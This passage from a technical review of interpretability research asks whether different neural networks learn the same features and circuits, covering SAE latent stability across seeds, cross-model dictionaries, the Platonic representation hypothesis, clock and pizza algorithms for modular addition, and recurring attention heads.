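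If a task involves several mechanisms, researchers can group the examples before they look for circuits. Rai, Geva and Yao clustered examples by which edges mattered for each one, without telling the algorithm which variant of the task an example came from. For all seven pairs of variants whose circuits had failed to transfer in either direction, the clusters largely separated the two variants. For the other pairs, circuits found from the clusters were not consistently more distinct than circuits found from random groups. The method is therefore a way to generate hypotheses about mechanisms, and the researchers present it as one.

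The last reply is to accept that a behaviour can have several valid explanations. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in two ways that posit different quantities but make the same predictions. If a circuit is meant to predict or change what a model does, it may not matter that another circuit would work equally well. It matters more to people who want to know which steps the model actually takes. Méloux and colleagues suggest that they demand an account of the parts the circuit leaves out, and evidence from several independent criteria. Bayat Makou and colleagues propose the simpler precaution of running the search several times and keeping only the edges that appear in most runs.

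## Whether different models learn the same features

The 300th neuron of one language model has no special relation to the 300th neuron of another, even if the models differ only in their random seeds. Two models may also have residual streams of different lengths. Researchers therefore cannot compare features across models by comparing their directions, and have to run both models on the same inputs and compare the results. How universal features appear depends a good deal on how researchers make this comparison.

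### Comparing features without shared coordinates

The simplest method is to correlate activations. Researchers record one unit from each model at every token of the same text and compute the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if the two activations rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if they have no linear relation. Comparing models with different tokenizers takes an extra step, because one tokenizer may keep "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9". *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) compares models only at points in the text where a token ends in every model.

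A high correlation shows that two units fire together on the sampled texts, but they may still detect different things. *Zoom In* makes this point with the example of fur and dog detectors. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 photographs show dogs and another 20 show other furry animals. If one unit fires on all 120 furry animals and the other only on the 100 dogs, their correlation is 0.90, although only the first would fire on a picture of a cat.

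Researchers also need a rule for pairing thousands of units. They can match each unit with its best counterpart in the other model, which lets several units share one counterpart, or they can require one-to-one pairs and use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose unit A1 has a similarity of 0.9 to B1 and 0.8 to B2, while A2 has 0.8 to B1 and 0.1 to B2. Pairing A1 with its best counterpart, B1, leaves A2 with B2 and gives a total of 1.0. The algorithm instead pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 1.6. Neither rule works well when a single latent in one model is split into several in the other. If one model has a latent for words in capitals and the other has three narrower latents that together cover the same words, each of the three will match it only partly.

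Some methods ignore individual units and compare whole spaces. *Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) measures how far two models agree about which inputs resemble each other. For m inputs, let K_A be the m × m table of dot products between model A's activation vectors, after subtracting their average, and let K_B be the same table for model B. Then

CKA = ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ / (‖K_A‖ ‖K_B‖)

where ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ means multiplying the tables entry by entry and adding up the products, and ‖K‖ is the square root of ⟨K, K⟩. This is the cosine similarity of the two tables, treated as long vectors. It works for models of different widths because both tables have m rows and m columns. A related measure, SVCCA, keeps each model's directions of highest variance and finds the combinations of them that correlate best across the two models.

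Both measures can be high even when no individual unit appears in both models. Suppose model A has two uncorrelated neurons of equal variance, and model B computes the same vector rotated by 45°. Rotation leaves all dot products unchanged, so CKA is exactly 1, but no neuron in A has a correlation above 0.71 with any neuron in B.

Finally, researchers can train one dictionary on several models at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues introduced *crosscoders* for this purpose in 2024. For two models, a crosscoder computes

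f = g(W_A h_A + W_B h_B + b)

ĥ_A = D_A f + b_A and ĥ_B = D_B f + b_B

Each latent in a crosscoder has one strength but two decoder directions, one for each model. If its direction for model A is close to zero, the latent seems to describe something that only model B represents. Researchers mostly use crosscoders to find what further training changed in an existing model. However, joint training can create false similarities and differences between the models. It may merge two distinct features into one latent because this uses fewer latents, and the sparsity penalty can make a shared feature look specific to one model.

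### Neurons that recur

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) correlated every pair of neurons across five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds, using 100 million tokens. Only 1–5% of neurons were universal, meaning that they had counterparts in the other models that consistently fired on the same inputs. These neurons usually had a clear interpretation and fell into a few families. Some switched off attention heads, some made the next-token prediction more or less certain, and some raised or lowered the probability of a particular set of tokens.

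This figure is low, but it measures shared neurons rather than shared features. If models store features in superposition, two models could represent the same features but spread them over their neurons differently, and so have hardly any neurons in common. This means that although a universal neuron is good evidence of a shared feature, the lack of a matching neuron is only weak evidence that a feature is not shared.

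*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed universal neurons through training. They appear early, become more common during training, and mostly remain universal between 100,000 and 300,000 steps, especially in the later layers. The paper also reports that setting universal neurons to zero changes the models' predictions, while setting all the others to zero changes them very little. The small effect of removing the others is surprising, because they are the great majority, and the result would be worth replicating before anyone builds on it.

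### Sparse autoencoder latents across models

If superposition hides shared features when neurons are compared, SAE latents should match better across models. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues found that latents from different small transformers were more similar to one another than to the neurons of their own model. Lan and colleagues (2024) paired the latents of separately trained SAEs by correlation and found similar feature spaces in different language models, especially in the middle layers. *Towards Universality* used the same kind of pairing to compare a transformer with Mamba, an architecture without attention heads, and found that many features had close counterparts in the other model.

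These studies support some universality, but Ognev and colleagues point out that pairing latents afterwards requires models with the same tokenizer and finds counterparts for only a minority of latents. The remaining latents may represent features that only one of the models has, or the other model's SAE may have happened to learn something else.

### Two dictionaries for one model

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how often SAEs learn different features when only their random starting weights differ. They trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the sixth MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Both SAEs describe the same activations, so their feature directions share coordinates and can be compared by cosine similarity instead of correlation.

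Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm to match latents twice, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same match both times and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. The SAEs shared 42% of their latents, while two SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. The choice of matching rule made little difference, because pairing each latent with its nearest neighbour gave most latents the same match.

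The share of an SAE's latents with no counterpart in any other SAE fell slowly as more SAEs were trained with different seeds. With nine seeds, it was still about 35% on average. The results fitted a formula in which this share levels off above zero, so training with more seeds may never find counterparts for all of the latents.

The unshared latents had worse labels on average, but some had very good ones, which suggests that not all of them are noise. For example, a latent in the first SAE fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well, with a score of 0.865. Its assigned partner in the second SAE fired on short fragments inside longer words, and the two had a similarity of only 0.10. A researcher who trained only the second SAE would not have found the first latent.

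The overlap also depends on how the SAEs are trained. It fell when Paulo and Belrose used a larger dictionary or let more latents be active at once, and rose with longer training. SAEs trained with the older sparsity penalty agreed better than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of small SAEs trained with that penalty on GPT-2 had found over 90% of latents in both seeds. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations but should not be taken as a list of the features the model actually uses.

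Two SAEs trained on the same language model can differ in most of their latents. So if SAEs trained on two different models share 30% of their latents, the models may have learned very different features or the same ones.

### What recurs when individual latents do not

An unshared latent could be a random artefact, or it could describe part of something real that another SAE divides up differently. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found evidence for the second possibility in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. For every latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a latent with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7.

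On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but few latents were close to that average. Many reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent *stable* if it reappears in at least 95% of runs and *unstable* if it reappears in at most 5%.

Stable latents contribute more than unstable ones to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. They also fire more than twice as often, on 0.44% of tokens compared with 0.18%, so the researchers allowed for this by removing four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. Removing the stable latents still had a far larger effect. Labels of unstable latents mentioned a substring in 38.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% for stable latents, whose labels more often described phrases, grammatical roles and broader topics.

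The unstable latents of one SAE nevertheless occupy much the same part of the activation space as those of another. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that one SAE has three latents along the axes of a three-dimensional space, and that a second SAE has latents in the directions

(2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) and (2/3, −1/3, 2/3)

These are also at right angles to one another, so both sets span the whole space. But the highest cosine between any latent in the first set and any in the second is 0.67, so at a threshold of 0.7 the two SAEs have no matching latents.

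SAEs trained with different seeds are more likely to learn different features when the model's own features have several dimensions. If a model represents weekdays as a circle, the SAEs can cut the circle into arcs at different places, and no set of cuts is more correct than another. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data. Their SAEs found the right low-dimensional space but not the individual features that the researchers had put into it.

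The overlap between real subspaces is weaker evidence than it seems, because these subspaces are large. The unstable latents effectively fill about 60% of the dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones, and even a random subspace with 60% of the dimensions would capture about 60% of a typical vector's squared length. A better test is to train a classifier to recognise unstable latents by their direction. A classifier trained on one SAE worked almost as well on the latents of another, with F1 scores of around 0.7, so the unstable directions tend to lie in a particular region.

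Researchers can also build more reproducible SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with the 16,384 latents that recurred most often. After brief training, it reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary SAE. Researchers could use SAEs built this way to compare models, but they would have to train several SAEs for each model.

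Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for a way to identify stable latents that needs only a single training run. They measured each latent's crowding as the average cosine between its decoder direction and the ten nearest directions in the same SAE. They expected isolated latents to be the stable ones, because every SAE should have to find an isolated direction, while a crowded region allows many arrangements.

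In SAEs on Pythia-70M, crowded latents were instead more likely to recur. In random pairs of one stable and one unstable latent, the stable one was more crowded about 82% of the time. Comparing how often the latents fired identified the stable one in only 61% of pairs.

Crowding alone could produce this result, since a latent in a dense region has more chances of a near match in the other SAE. Lim and colleagues therefore checked whether matched latents fire on the same tokens, and found a median correlation of 0.90. A latent's second-best match had a correlation of at most 0.03. The match was best in the most crowded regions. These latents seem to be the same in both SAEs, which is hard to explain if their directions are arbitrary within a shared space. Perhaps both accounts are right about different latents, if some regions contain many distinct features that every SAE finds and others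 contain structure that can be divided up in many ways.

Lim and colleagues also confirmed that stability depends heavily on how the dictionary is trained. After training on a billion tokens, 64% of latents were stable across three seeds when 64 could be active at a time, and 56% were stable when 128 could. With 256 active latents, only 3.4% were stable, partly because nearly four fifths of the dictionary had hardly fired.

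*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more training data makes SAE latents more reproducible. It compared SAEs trained on between 5 million and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. Reconstruction and the ability of single latents to identify a given concept were close to the reference almost from the start, but the latents themselves took much longer to settle. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of latents closely matched one in the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Stopping training when reconstruction stops improving therefore means stopping well before the latents are reproducible.

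More data alone may not make SAEs learn the same latents, however. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on more and more data converge on the same latents, but only if a single dictionary fits the data best and training finds it. If several dictionaries fit equally well, more data does not determine which one an SAE learns. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on 8 billion tokens, 16 times as many as the reference SAEs here used, and more than half of the latents still differed between the two.

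### Separating the model from the measuring tool

Suppose that two dictionaries disagree. What might have caused it depends on what the researchers varied:

| Comparison | Possible causes of disagreement |
|---|---|
| Two SAEs on one language model | The training of the SAEs |
| SAEs on two language models that differ only in seed | The training of the SAEs, and random choices in training the language models |
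| SAEs on language models from different families | All of these, and differences in architecture, size, tokenizer and training text |

The last comparison alone cannot distinguish these causes. Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, show how easily relying on it can mislead, using a test that does not involve SAEs. They treat a transformer's layers as steps in time. At a given depth, they fit a matrix that describes how a chosen set of measurements of the residual stream changes from one layer to the next. Changing coordinates changes the matrix but not its eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches or shrinks certain directions, so the eigenvalues can be compared between two models that share no coordinates.

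Dhor and Chen estimated sampling error by splitting each model's data in half, fitting both halves, and measuring the distance between the two sets of eigenvalues. They counted two models as different if the distance between their eigenvalues was greater than this error. By that rule, all 36 comparisons between models from different families showed a difference. On its own, this would have looked like clear evidence against universality.

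But Dhor and Chen had also included copies of Pythia-160M that shared the same architecture, training data and data order, and differed only in their starting weights. These copies also came out as distinct in all 9 comparisons. Even the most similar pair was 4.64 times as far apart as sampling error allowed. Dhor and Chen conclude that a test that separates two models trained in the same way cannot serve as a criterion for universality.

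The sampling error turned out to be unsuitable for judging the distances between models. It measures how much the eigenvalues change with a new sample of text, but not the error from fitting a separate, imperfect description to each model, which more text does not remove. The distances were still informative when compared with each other. At the middle depth, models that differed only in seed were typically 13.7 times the sampling error apart, and models from different families 23 times. Dhor and Chen therefore recommend judging a difference between two models against the differences between seeds of the same model.

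Ognev and colleagues ran a control of this kind for SAE latents. They trained separate SAEs on four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. They then matched each latent with the most correlated latent in another model's SAE. The median correlation was 0.45, compared with 0.77 for two SAEs trained on the same Qwen3 model.

The 0.45 should therefore be compared with 0.77, not 1, and with the 0.14 that the researchers got by matching the raw coordinates of the residual streams without a dictionary. On that scale, latents from different families are about halfway between unrelated and as similar as the method can show. The drop from 0.77 to 0.45 is probably a real difference between the models, though the 0.77 comes from a single pair of SAEs. The study didn't compare language models that differ only in seed, so we don't know how much of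 the drop would remain between two such models.

### One dictionary for four models

Ognev and colleagues' main experiment avoids matching altogether. Their SharedSAE has 32,768 latents that all four models share, and each model has its own encoder and decoder. It learns as follows:

1. Each model reads the same text, and its encoder computes a strength for every latent.
2. The method rescales each model's strengths, so that a model with large activations does not dominate, and adds them up. The 128 latents with the highest totals become the active ones for all four models. Half of the time, one randomly chosen model makes the selection alone.
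3. Each decoder reconstructs its own model's activation from that model's strengths, and also from the strengths of each other model.

Because one model is enough to select the features, researchers can use the dictionary later without running all four. An ordinary crosscoder explains 57% of the variance on average, compared with 80% for SharedSAE and 83% for a separate SAE on each model.

When each model selects latents by itself, the strengths of the same latent in two models have a median correlation of 0.785, compared with 0.428 on the same text for separate SAEs matched afterwards. On a typical token, the four models independently select 59 of their 128 latents in common, while chance would give about 3. These results suggest that the low agreement between separate SAEs came largely from the SAEs themselves.

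Training rewarded this agreement. The decoders had to reconstruct each model from the others' latent strengths, which pushes a latent to mean the same thing in every model. In an earlier version of the experiment, removing that requirement lowered the correlation from 0.87 to 0.70 and halved the overlap between the texts that most strongly activated a latent in each model. Much of the agreement remained, though latents were still selected jointly across the models for part of the training.

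Ognev and colleagues also froze the dictionary and attached a new model, Qwen3.5-2B, in which three of every four blocks use a different kind of attention. They trained only the new model's encoder and decoder, and its latents correlated with those of the original models just as well, at 0.784. This is reassuring, but the new model was limited to latents selected using the other models. In a second test, they fitted a linear map from each model's activations to every other's. These maps explained 61% of the variance, compared with 73% for mapping through the shared latents. The latents thus capture something that the models share beyond a general linear resemblance.

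There is less evidence that the models use the shared latents in the same way. The researchers scored how well each latent's effect on the output fitted its label, and these scores had an average correlation of only 0.48 between models. Labels written for one model described a latent's activity in the others fairly well, but only a minority of latents had a clear enough label to be included in that test.

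The study also found that features can seem unique to one model when the sample is too small. Of the latents that appeared to belong to a single model in a sample of 20,000 tokens, only 22% still did after the researchers extended the sample to 100,000 tokens, while 36% turned out to be shared and the rest were too rare to classify. All the study's results come from small models reading English educational web text, at one late point in each network.

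### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Some researchers expect much more convergence than these experiments can show. Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which holds that increasingly capable networks converge towards a shared statistical model of reality, even if they learn from different data, for different purposes, or from images instead of text. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects, as photographs and captions would be different shadows of the same world.

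Huh and colleagues' evidence comes from pairs of images and captions. For each pair, they find the k images that a vision model places nearest to the image, and the k captions that a language model places nearest to the caption. They then calculate the share of pairs that appear in both lists. If k is 10 and the lists share 3 pairs, the score is 0.3. They average this score over all the pairs, and found that it increases as models become more capable.

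Three papers from 2026 dispute what this shows, and Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, compare them. Gröger and colleagues corrected the scores for chance by shuffling the inputs, so that images no longer belonged to their captions. If c is a high score among the shuffled pairings, the corrected score is

(s − c) / (s_max − c)

or 0 if s is below c. A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 and a maximum of 1 becomes 0.20. After this correction, the overlap between neighbours still grew with model size, but the growth in CKA largely disappeared. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on local neighbourhoods and not on a common overall geometry, which they called the *Aristotelian* representation hypothesis.

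Koepke et al. also challenged the local evidence. They used much larger sets of images and captions and found that the overlap collapsed if k stayed the same. They took this to mean that models share only a coarse structure. But You et al. found both local and global agreement when they linked all inputs into a minimum spanning tree, the shortest network that joins every point.

Shi and colleagues argue that these papers reach different conclusions because some of their tests are stricter than others. The hypothesis is that all distances match across models, which is the strictest test. The original evidence compares only lists of neighbours, which is one of the weakest tests because two models can have identical lists even if every distance differs.

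Shi and colleagues also question each of the critics' results. The ten nearest captions among 1,000 may all be about dogs, whereas the ten nearest among 100,000 may all be about dogs on beaches, so enlarging the set without changing k, the number of neighbours compared, tests finer distinctions. When Shi and colleagues increased k in proportion to the size of the set, the overlap stayed nearly constant. For CKA, Gröger and colleagues had taken the highest score over all pairs of layers, and the highest of many scores is partly due to chance. On one family of language models, correcting that maximum for chance turned a rising trend into a falling one, but the trend kept its direction when Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers. About 88% of the spanning-tree links that models share join a point to its nearest neighbour, so comparing trees mostly repeats the nearest-neighbour test with k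 = 1.

It is therefore still unclear whether the overall geometry converges. Convergence would make it more plausible that models learn the same features, but researchers would still have to find those features. All of these scores depend on distances or neighbours, which a rotation leaves unchanged, so they cannot show whether two models divide the space into the same units.

### High-low frequency detectors in mice

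The most distant comparison is with animal brains, which learn by a different procedure. The image classifiers that Olah and colleagues studied all had high-low frequency detectors, which fire at boundaries between fine detail and smooth texture. *Bipartite Invariance in Mouse Primary Visual Cortex* (Ding et al., 2023) described something similar in mice. The researchers trained a network to predict how individual neurons in the visual cortex respond to images, used it to generate varied images that should excite a given neuron, and showed these images to the mice.

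They found neurons whose field of view has two parts. One part responds to a fixed pattern, and the other to a texture that can shift without reducing the response. In natural images that excite these neurons, the line between the two parts tends to follow the edge of an object, where the spatial frequency changes. The resemblance to high-low frequency detectors is suggestive because such boundaries help separate objects from their background, which both a mouse and a classifier need to do. But the resemblance is only between responses, as with the fur and dog detectors, so the mouse's neurons may detect the boundary by a different computation.

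## Whether different models learn the same circuits

Models can share features without sharing circuits. To compare circuits, researchers have to know how each model computes its output from its input, and they can rarely work this out for a language model. The most detailed dispute about universal circuits is therefore about tiny networks that learn arithmetic, where researchers can work out nearly the whole algorithm.

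### Addition on a clock face

The task is modular addition. Given a and b, the network must output the remainder when a + b is divided by p. With p = 12 this is clock arithmetic, where five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. The network receives the numbers as arbitrary symbols and has to learn from examples that they form a circle.

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues reverse engineered a small transformer that had learned this task with p = 113. Its algorithm, which later papers call the *clock*, has three steps:

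1. Turn each number into an angle. At frequency k, the number a gets the angle 2πka/p, which the network stores as a cosine and a sine.
2. Add the two angles, using the identity cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and the matching identity for the sine.
3. Compare the result with the angle of every possible answer c, and add up the scores over a few frequencies.

The score for answer c is

score(c) = cos(2πk₁(a + b − c)/p) + cos(2πk₂(a + b − c)/p) + …

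If p = 12, a = 9 and b = 5, the right answer is 2. With k = 1 alone, 2 scores 1 and 3 scores 0.87, so a little noise could give 3 the higher score. At k = 5, neighbouring numbers are 150° apart, so 3 scores −0.87. Adding the scores from both frequencies gives 2 for the right answer and 0 for 3. The highest-scoring wrong answers are now 0 and 4, which each total 1. Using several frequencies thus gives a safer margin than using one, but many different sets of frequencies would work.

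### Clock or pizza

The second step requires the network to multiply numbers that depend on a by numbers that depend on b. Attention can do this because it multiplies values by attention weights that depend on the input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested what happens without this multiplication. They trained one-layer transformers with p = 59, and in some of them they fixed the attention so that every position always got the same weight. The networks with fixed attention also learned to add.

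Zhong and colleagues concluded that such a network averages the two points on the circle and works with the midpoint. On a clock face, the midpoint of 9 and 5 lies on the line through 1 and 7, and so does the midpoint of every other pair whose sum is 2. The network therefore only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. The regions around these lines look like slices, hence the name *pizza*. This method needs absolute values, which ReLU neurons can easily compute, instead of multiplication. At a single frequency, its score is

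|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The first factor measures how far the midpoint is from the centre of the circle, and the second is the clock's score. With k = 1, the first factor is 0.5 for 9 and 5. It is 0 for 9 and 3, which are opposite each other, so the network needs another frequency to find the answer.

The extra factor makes the two algorithms distinguishable. When Zhong and colleagues kept just one circle of the fixed-attention network's input vectors, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its outputs and the clock formula about 75%. Accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between a and b, as expected from the pizza algorithm. In a network with ordinary attention, accuracy did not depend on the difference.

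They then continuously varied the share of learned attention that a network kept. As this share rose, networks switched from pizza to clock, and wider networks switched at a higher share. Some networks seemed to use both algorithms. Every network in this comparison answered held-out questions perfectly, so a small change in the architecture changed the algorithm without changing the behaviour. If clock and pizza are different algorithms, this is evidence against even weak universality.

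The comparison also left out most of the networks. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles by Zhong and colleagues' strict criterion, and 6–12% of those with two to four layers did. Others used lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out in detail how these networks add.

### From rotations to other groups

*A Toy Model of Universality* treats the clock as one case of a method for any finite group. The network represents each element g as a matrix ρ(g), chosen so that multiplying matrices gives the same result as combining elements. It multiplies ρ(a) by ρ(b), and scores each answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of

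ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹)

where c⁻¹ is the element that undoes c. If c is the right answer, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. In modular addition, the matrices are rotations. The trace of a rotation by angle θ is 2 cos θ, so the method gives twice the clock's score.

Permutations of five objects offer a wider choice of matrices. One set assigns 1 to permutations that take an even number of swaps and −1 to those that take an odd number. Another consists of 4×4 matrices. These two sets were the most common across 50 seeds, but some networks learned others, and one set never appeared. The number of sets each network learned also varied, and transformers consistently learned fewer than plain MLP networks, despite having more parameters.

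There is good causal evidence for the shared algorithm. In one network, removing the part of the MLP activations that corresponds to the 4×4 products raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than random guessing. However, these products accounted for only 11% of the variance in the neurons involved. Most of the rest depended on a alone or b alone, so another explanation of how the neurons compute the answer remains possible.

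Stander and colleagues (2024) studied networks that had learned permutations under the same conditions, and described their circuits in terms of *cosets*. In clock arithmetic, a coset is a set of numbers with the same remainder after division by a number such as 3. Cosets can be used to add 9 and 5 on a 12-hour clock. Divided by 3, the two numbers leave remainders of 0 and 2, so their sum leaves 2 and must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. Divided by 4, they each leave 1, so their sum leaves 2 and must be 2, 6 or 10. The answer is 2, the only number in both sets.

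The cosine formula can carry out this procedure, even though the procedure is stated without angles. With p = 12 and k = 4, the formula gives a score of 1 to exactly 2, 5, 8 and 11. With k = 3, it does so for exactly 2, 6 and 10. It is therefore correct to describe a network that uses these two frequencies either as adding angles or as intersecting cosets.

### One abstract algorithm

If p is prime, like 59 or 113, there are no such remainders to use. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) extended the coset account with *approximate cosets*, sets of numbers that a neuron treats as similar rather than equivalent. For example, a neuron with the activation cos(2π·5x/12) is positive for 2, 7, 0, 5 and 10, which are neighbours when one counts around a 12-hour clock in steps of five. Several neurons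 with different frequencies each narrow the answer to such a set, and the answer that fits all of them gets the highest score.

McCracken and colleagues also estimated how many frequencies this takes. If a network uses m randomly chosen frequencies, the right answer has a score of m. With probability at least r, it leads every wrong answer by more than δm if

m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2r)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

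For p = 59, it takes 5 frequencies to have a 90% chance of a lead of one tenth. For a modulus ten times as large, it takes 7. This slow growth matches the findings from trained networks.

McCracken and colleagues tested the account on MLP networks and transformers with one to four layers. Over a wide range of training settings, they could replace the first layer's neurons with fitted waves and keep full accuracy. The number of frequencies a network learned, however, depended on its architecture. MLP networks with one hidden layer and no trainable input vectors learned every available frequency, about p/2 of them, but an extra layer or trainable input vectors reduced this to a handful, and the researchers don't know why.

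Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, returned to clocks and pizzas. They started from the finding that a first-layer neuron's input is roughly

cos(2πka/p + φ) + cos(2πkb/p + ψ)

where φ and ψ are constants, called phases, that training sets for each neuron. They proved that if φ and ψ are equal in every neuron, the inputs to all neurons with the same frequency together form a flat disc, which is the pizza. If the phases are independent, they form a torus, the surface of a ring. The clock's circle can't occur in either case. They then examined networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one of each kind. In both, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variance in such a group of neurons, so the supposed clock was also a disc. After repeating the comparison on hundreds of networks, they concluded that the clock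 does not arise naturally in practice.

The clock and the pizza can differ only in how the neurons' phases are distributed. Suppose each neuron applies a ReLU to the sum above and has an output weight of cos(2πkc/p + φ + ψ) for answer c. If φ and ψ are independent, the average over many neurons is proportional to the clock's score, although no neuron multiplies anything. If φ and ψ are equal within each neuron, the average is proportional to the pizza's score.

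*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that, for any odd prime p, the probability that a network built in the first way gives the right answer approaches 1 as the network gets wider. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves a similar result for three constructions, which use cosine waves, square waves or both. Perfect accuracy is therefore weak evidence of which version a network has learned.

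Whether these networks agree depends on the level at which one describes them:

| What one compares | Do the networks agree? |
|---|---|
| The frequencies or matrices they learn | No, these vary between seeds |
| How many frequencies or sets of matrices they learn | No, this varies with the architecture and the seed |
| Clock or pizza | Disputed |
| The general method of combining several waves or cosets | Yes, in the networks that researchers have analysed in detail |

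The case for a single abstract algorithm is good for modular addition but weaker beyond it. The two papers that argue for it come largely from the same team, and their extension to permutations relies on Stander and colleagues' results instead of new experiments. McCracken and colleagues did not examine the many groups between modular addition and permutations. A sufficiently abstract description will also fit almost any network that solves the task. Less abstract descriptions still matter for predicting errors, since the pizza algorithm with one frequency fails on opposite numbers, unlike the clock algorithm.

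### Attention heads that keep reappearing

Researchers have no complete algorithm to compare across large language models, so they look for recurring parts. Trott (2025) points out in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that two circuits can be "the same" in several ways: they can do the same job, form at the same point in training, sit at a similar depth, connect to other parts in the same way, or occupy similar regions of weight space. An attention head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect it to match across models.

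Induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, meet four of these criteria. Trott cites studies that found them in models of various sizes, at similar relative depths, after similar amounts of training, and always paired with a previous-token head. He suggests these similarities arise because the task is so basic. Any model that predicts text benefits from noticing repetition, and repetition is defined in terms of tokens rather than human concepts.

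A second example is successor heads, attention heads that move from one item in an ordered sequence to the next, such as from "Monday" to "Tuesday" or from one number to the next. Gould and colleagues (2023) found them in several model families, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2, at sizes from 31 million to 12 billion parameters. They also reported features in these heads that track a number's last digit, which suggests that the models share part of the mechanism as well as the behaviour.

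Induction heads recur across language models, but *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models rely less on these heads for individual tasks as they memorise those tasks in their weights. Finding an induction head in a new model therefore does not show how much the model depends on it.

### Across seeds, sizes and training

Trott tested two of his criteria on previous-token heads, the first half of the induction circuit. He used nine seeds of four Pythia models, with 14 million to 410 million parameters, at 16 points in training. For each head, he measured the average share of attention that went to the preceding token.

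These heads appeared at about the same time in every model, after roughly 1,000 training steps or 2 billion tokens. He found that the curves of the strongest head's score during training had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same model and 0.95 between models of different sizes. Curves that all start low and rise once will correlate strongly anyway, so the similar timing is more informative than these correlations. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier, and their strongest heads paid more attention to the preceding token.

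The heads' location was less consistent. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others, and there was little agreement between models of different sizes. Trott measured only where the heads attend, so the study does not show that these heads contribute to the output in the same way.

Tigges and colleagues (2024) tracked whole circuits through training in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The circuits developed at similar points in training across model sizes. Within a model, the overall algorithm stayed the same even when the heads implementing parts of it changed. Biderman and colleagues add that the neurons involved changed considerably. They conclude that a statement like "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" describes an incidental detail of one model at one moment, and that a scientific theory should describe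 mechanisms at a level where they are stable.

That level may not always exist. Biderman and colleagues cite Rivière and Trott (2025), who found that the attention heads most responsible for distinguishing a word's senses were in different layers depending on the random seed. They also cite several studies where the high-level mechanism itself varied, so models that agree on ordinary inputs can behave differently on unusual ones. Li and colleagues (2025), for example, trained hundreds of small models and linked particular attention patterns to how the models behaved on inputs unlike their training data.

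### A model without attention heads

A stricter test is to change the architecture. Mamba, which has no attention heads, reads the text one token at a time and updates an internal state that carries information forward. *Towards Universality* compares a Mamba model with 130 million parameters to Pythia-160M, which has the same tokenizer and training text.

The paper includes the control that the comparison of four model families lacked, a second Pythia model with a different seed. The authors matched each SAE latent in Pythia with the most correlated latent elsewhere:

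| Pythia-160M compared with | Average correlation of the best match |
|---|---|
| A second set of SAEs on the same model | 0.81 |
| A Pythia model with another seed | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

Changing the architecture thus lowered the average by only 0.02 more than changing the seed did. Matched latents also tended to be at the same relative depth. This is some of the best evidence that different models share features, though it is strongest for simple features. Pairs with a correlation near 1 mostly responded to single tokens, such as a punctuation mark or a suffix, while more complex pairs usually scored between 0.3 and 0.8.

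The paper also describes an induction circuit in Mamba, with a structure analogous to the transformer's and one notable difference. Mamba often writes information about a token into its state at the next token's position, using a step that blends each token with the few before it. In a transformer, a previous-token head brings the two tokens together. Both architectures seem to solve the problem by linking each token to the one before it, but through different mechanisms, as weak universality predicts.

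### Across human languages

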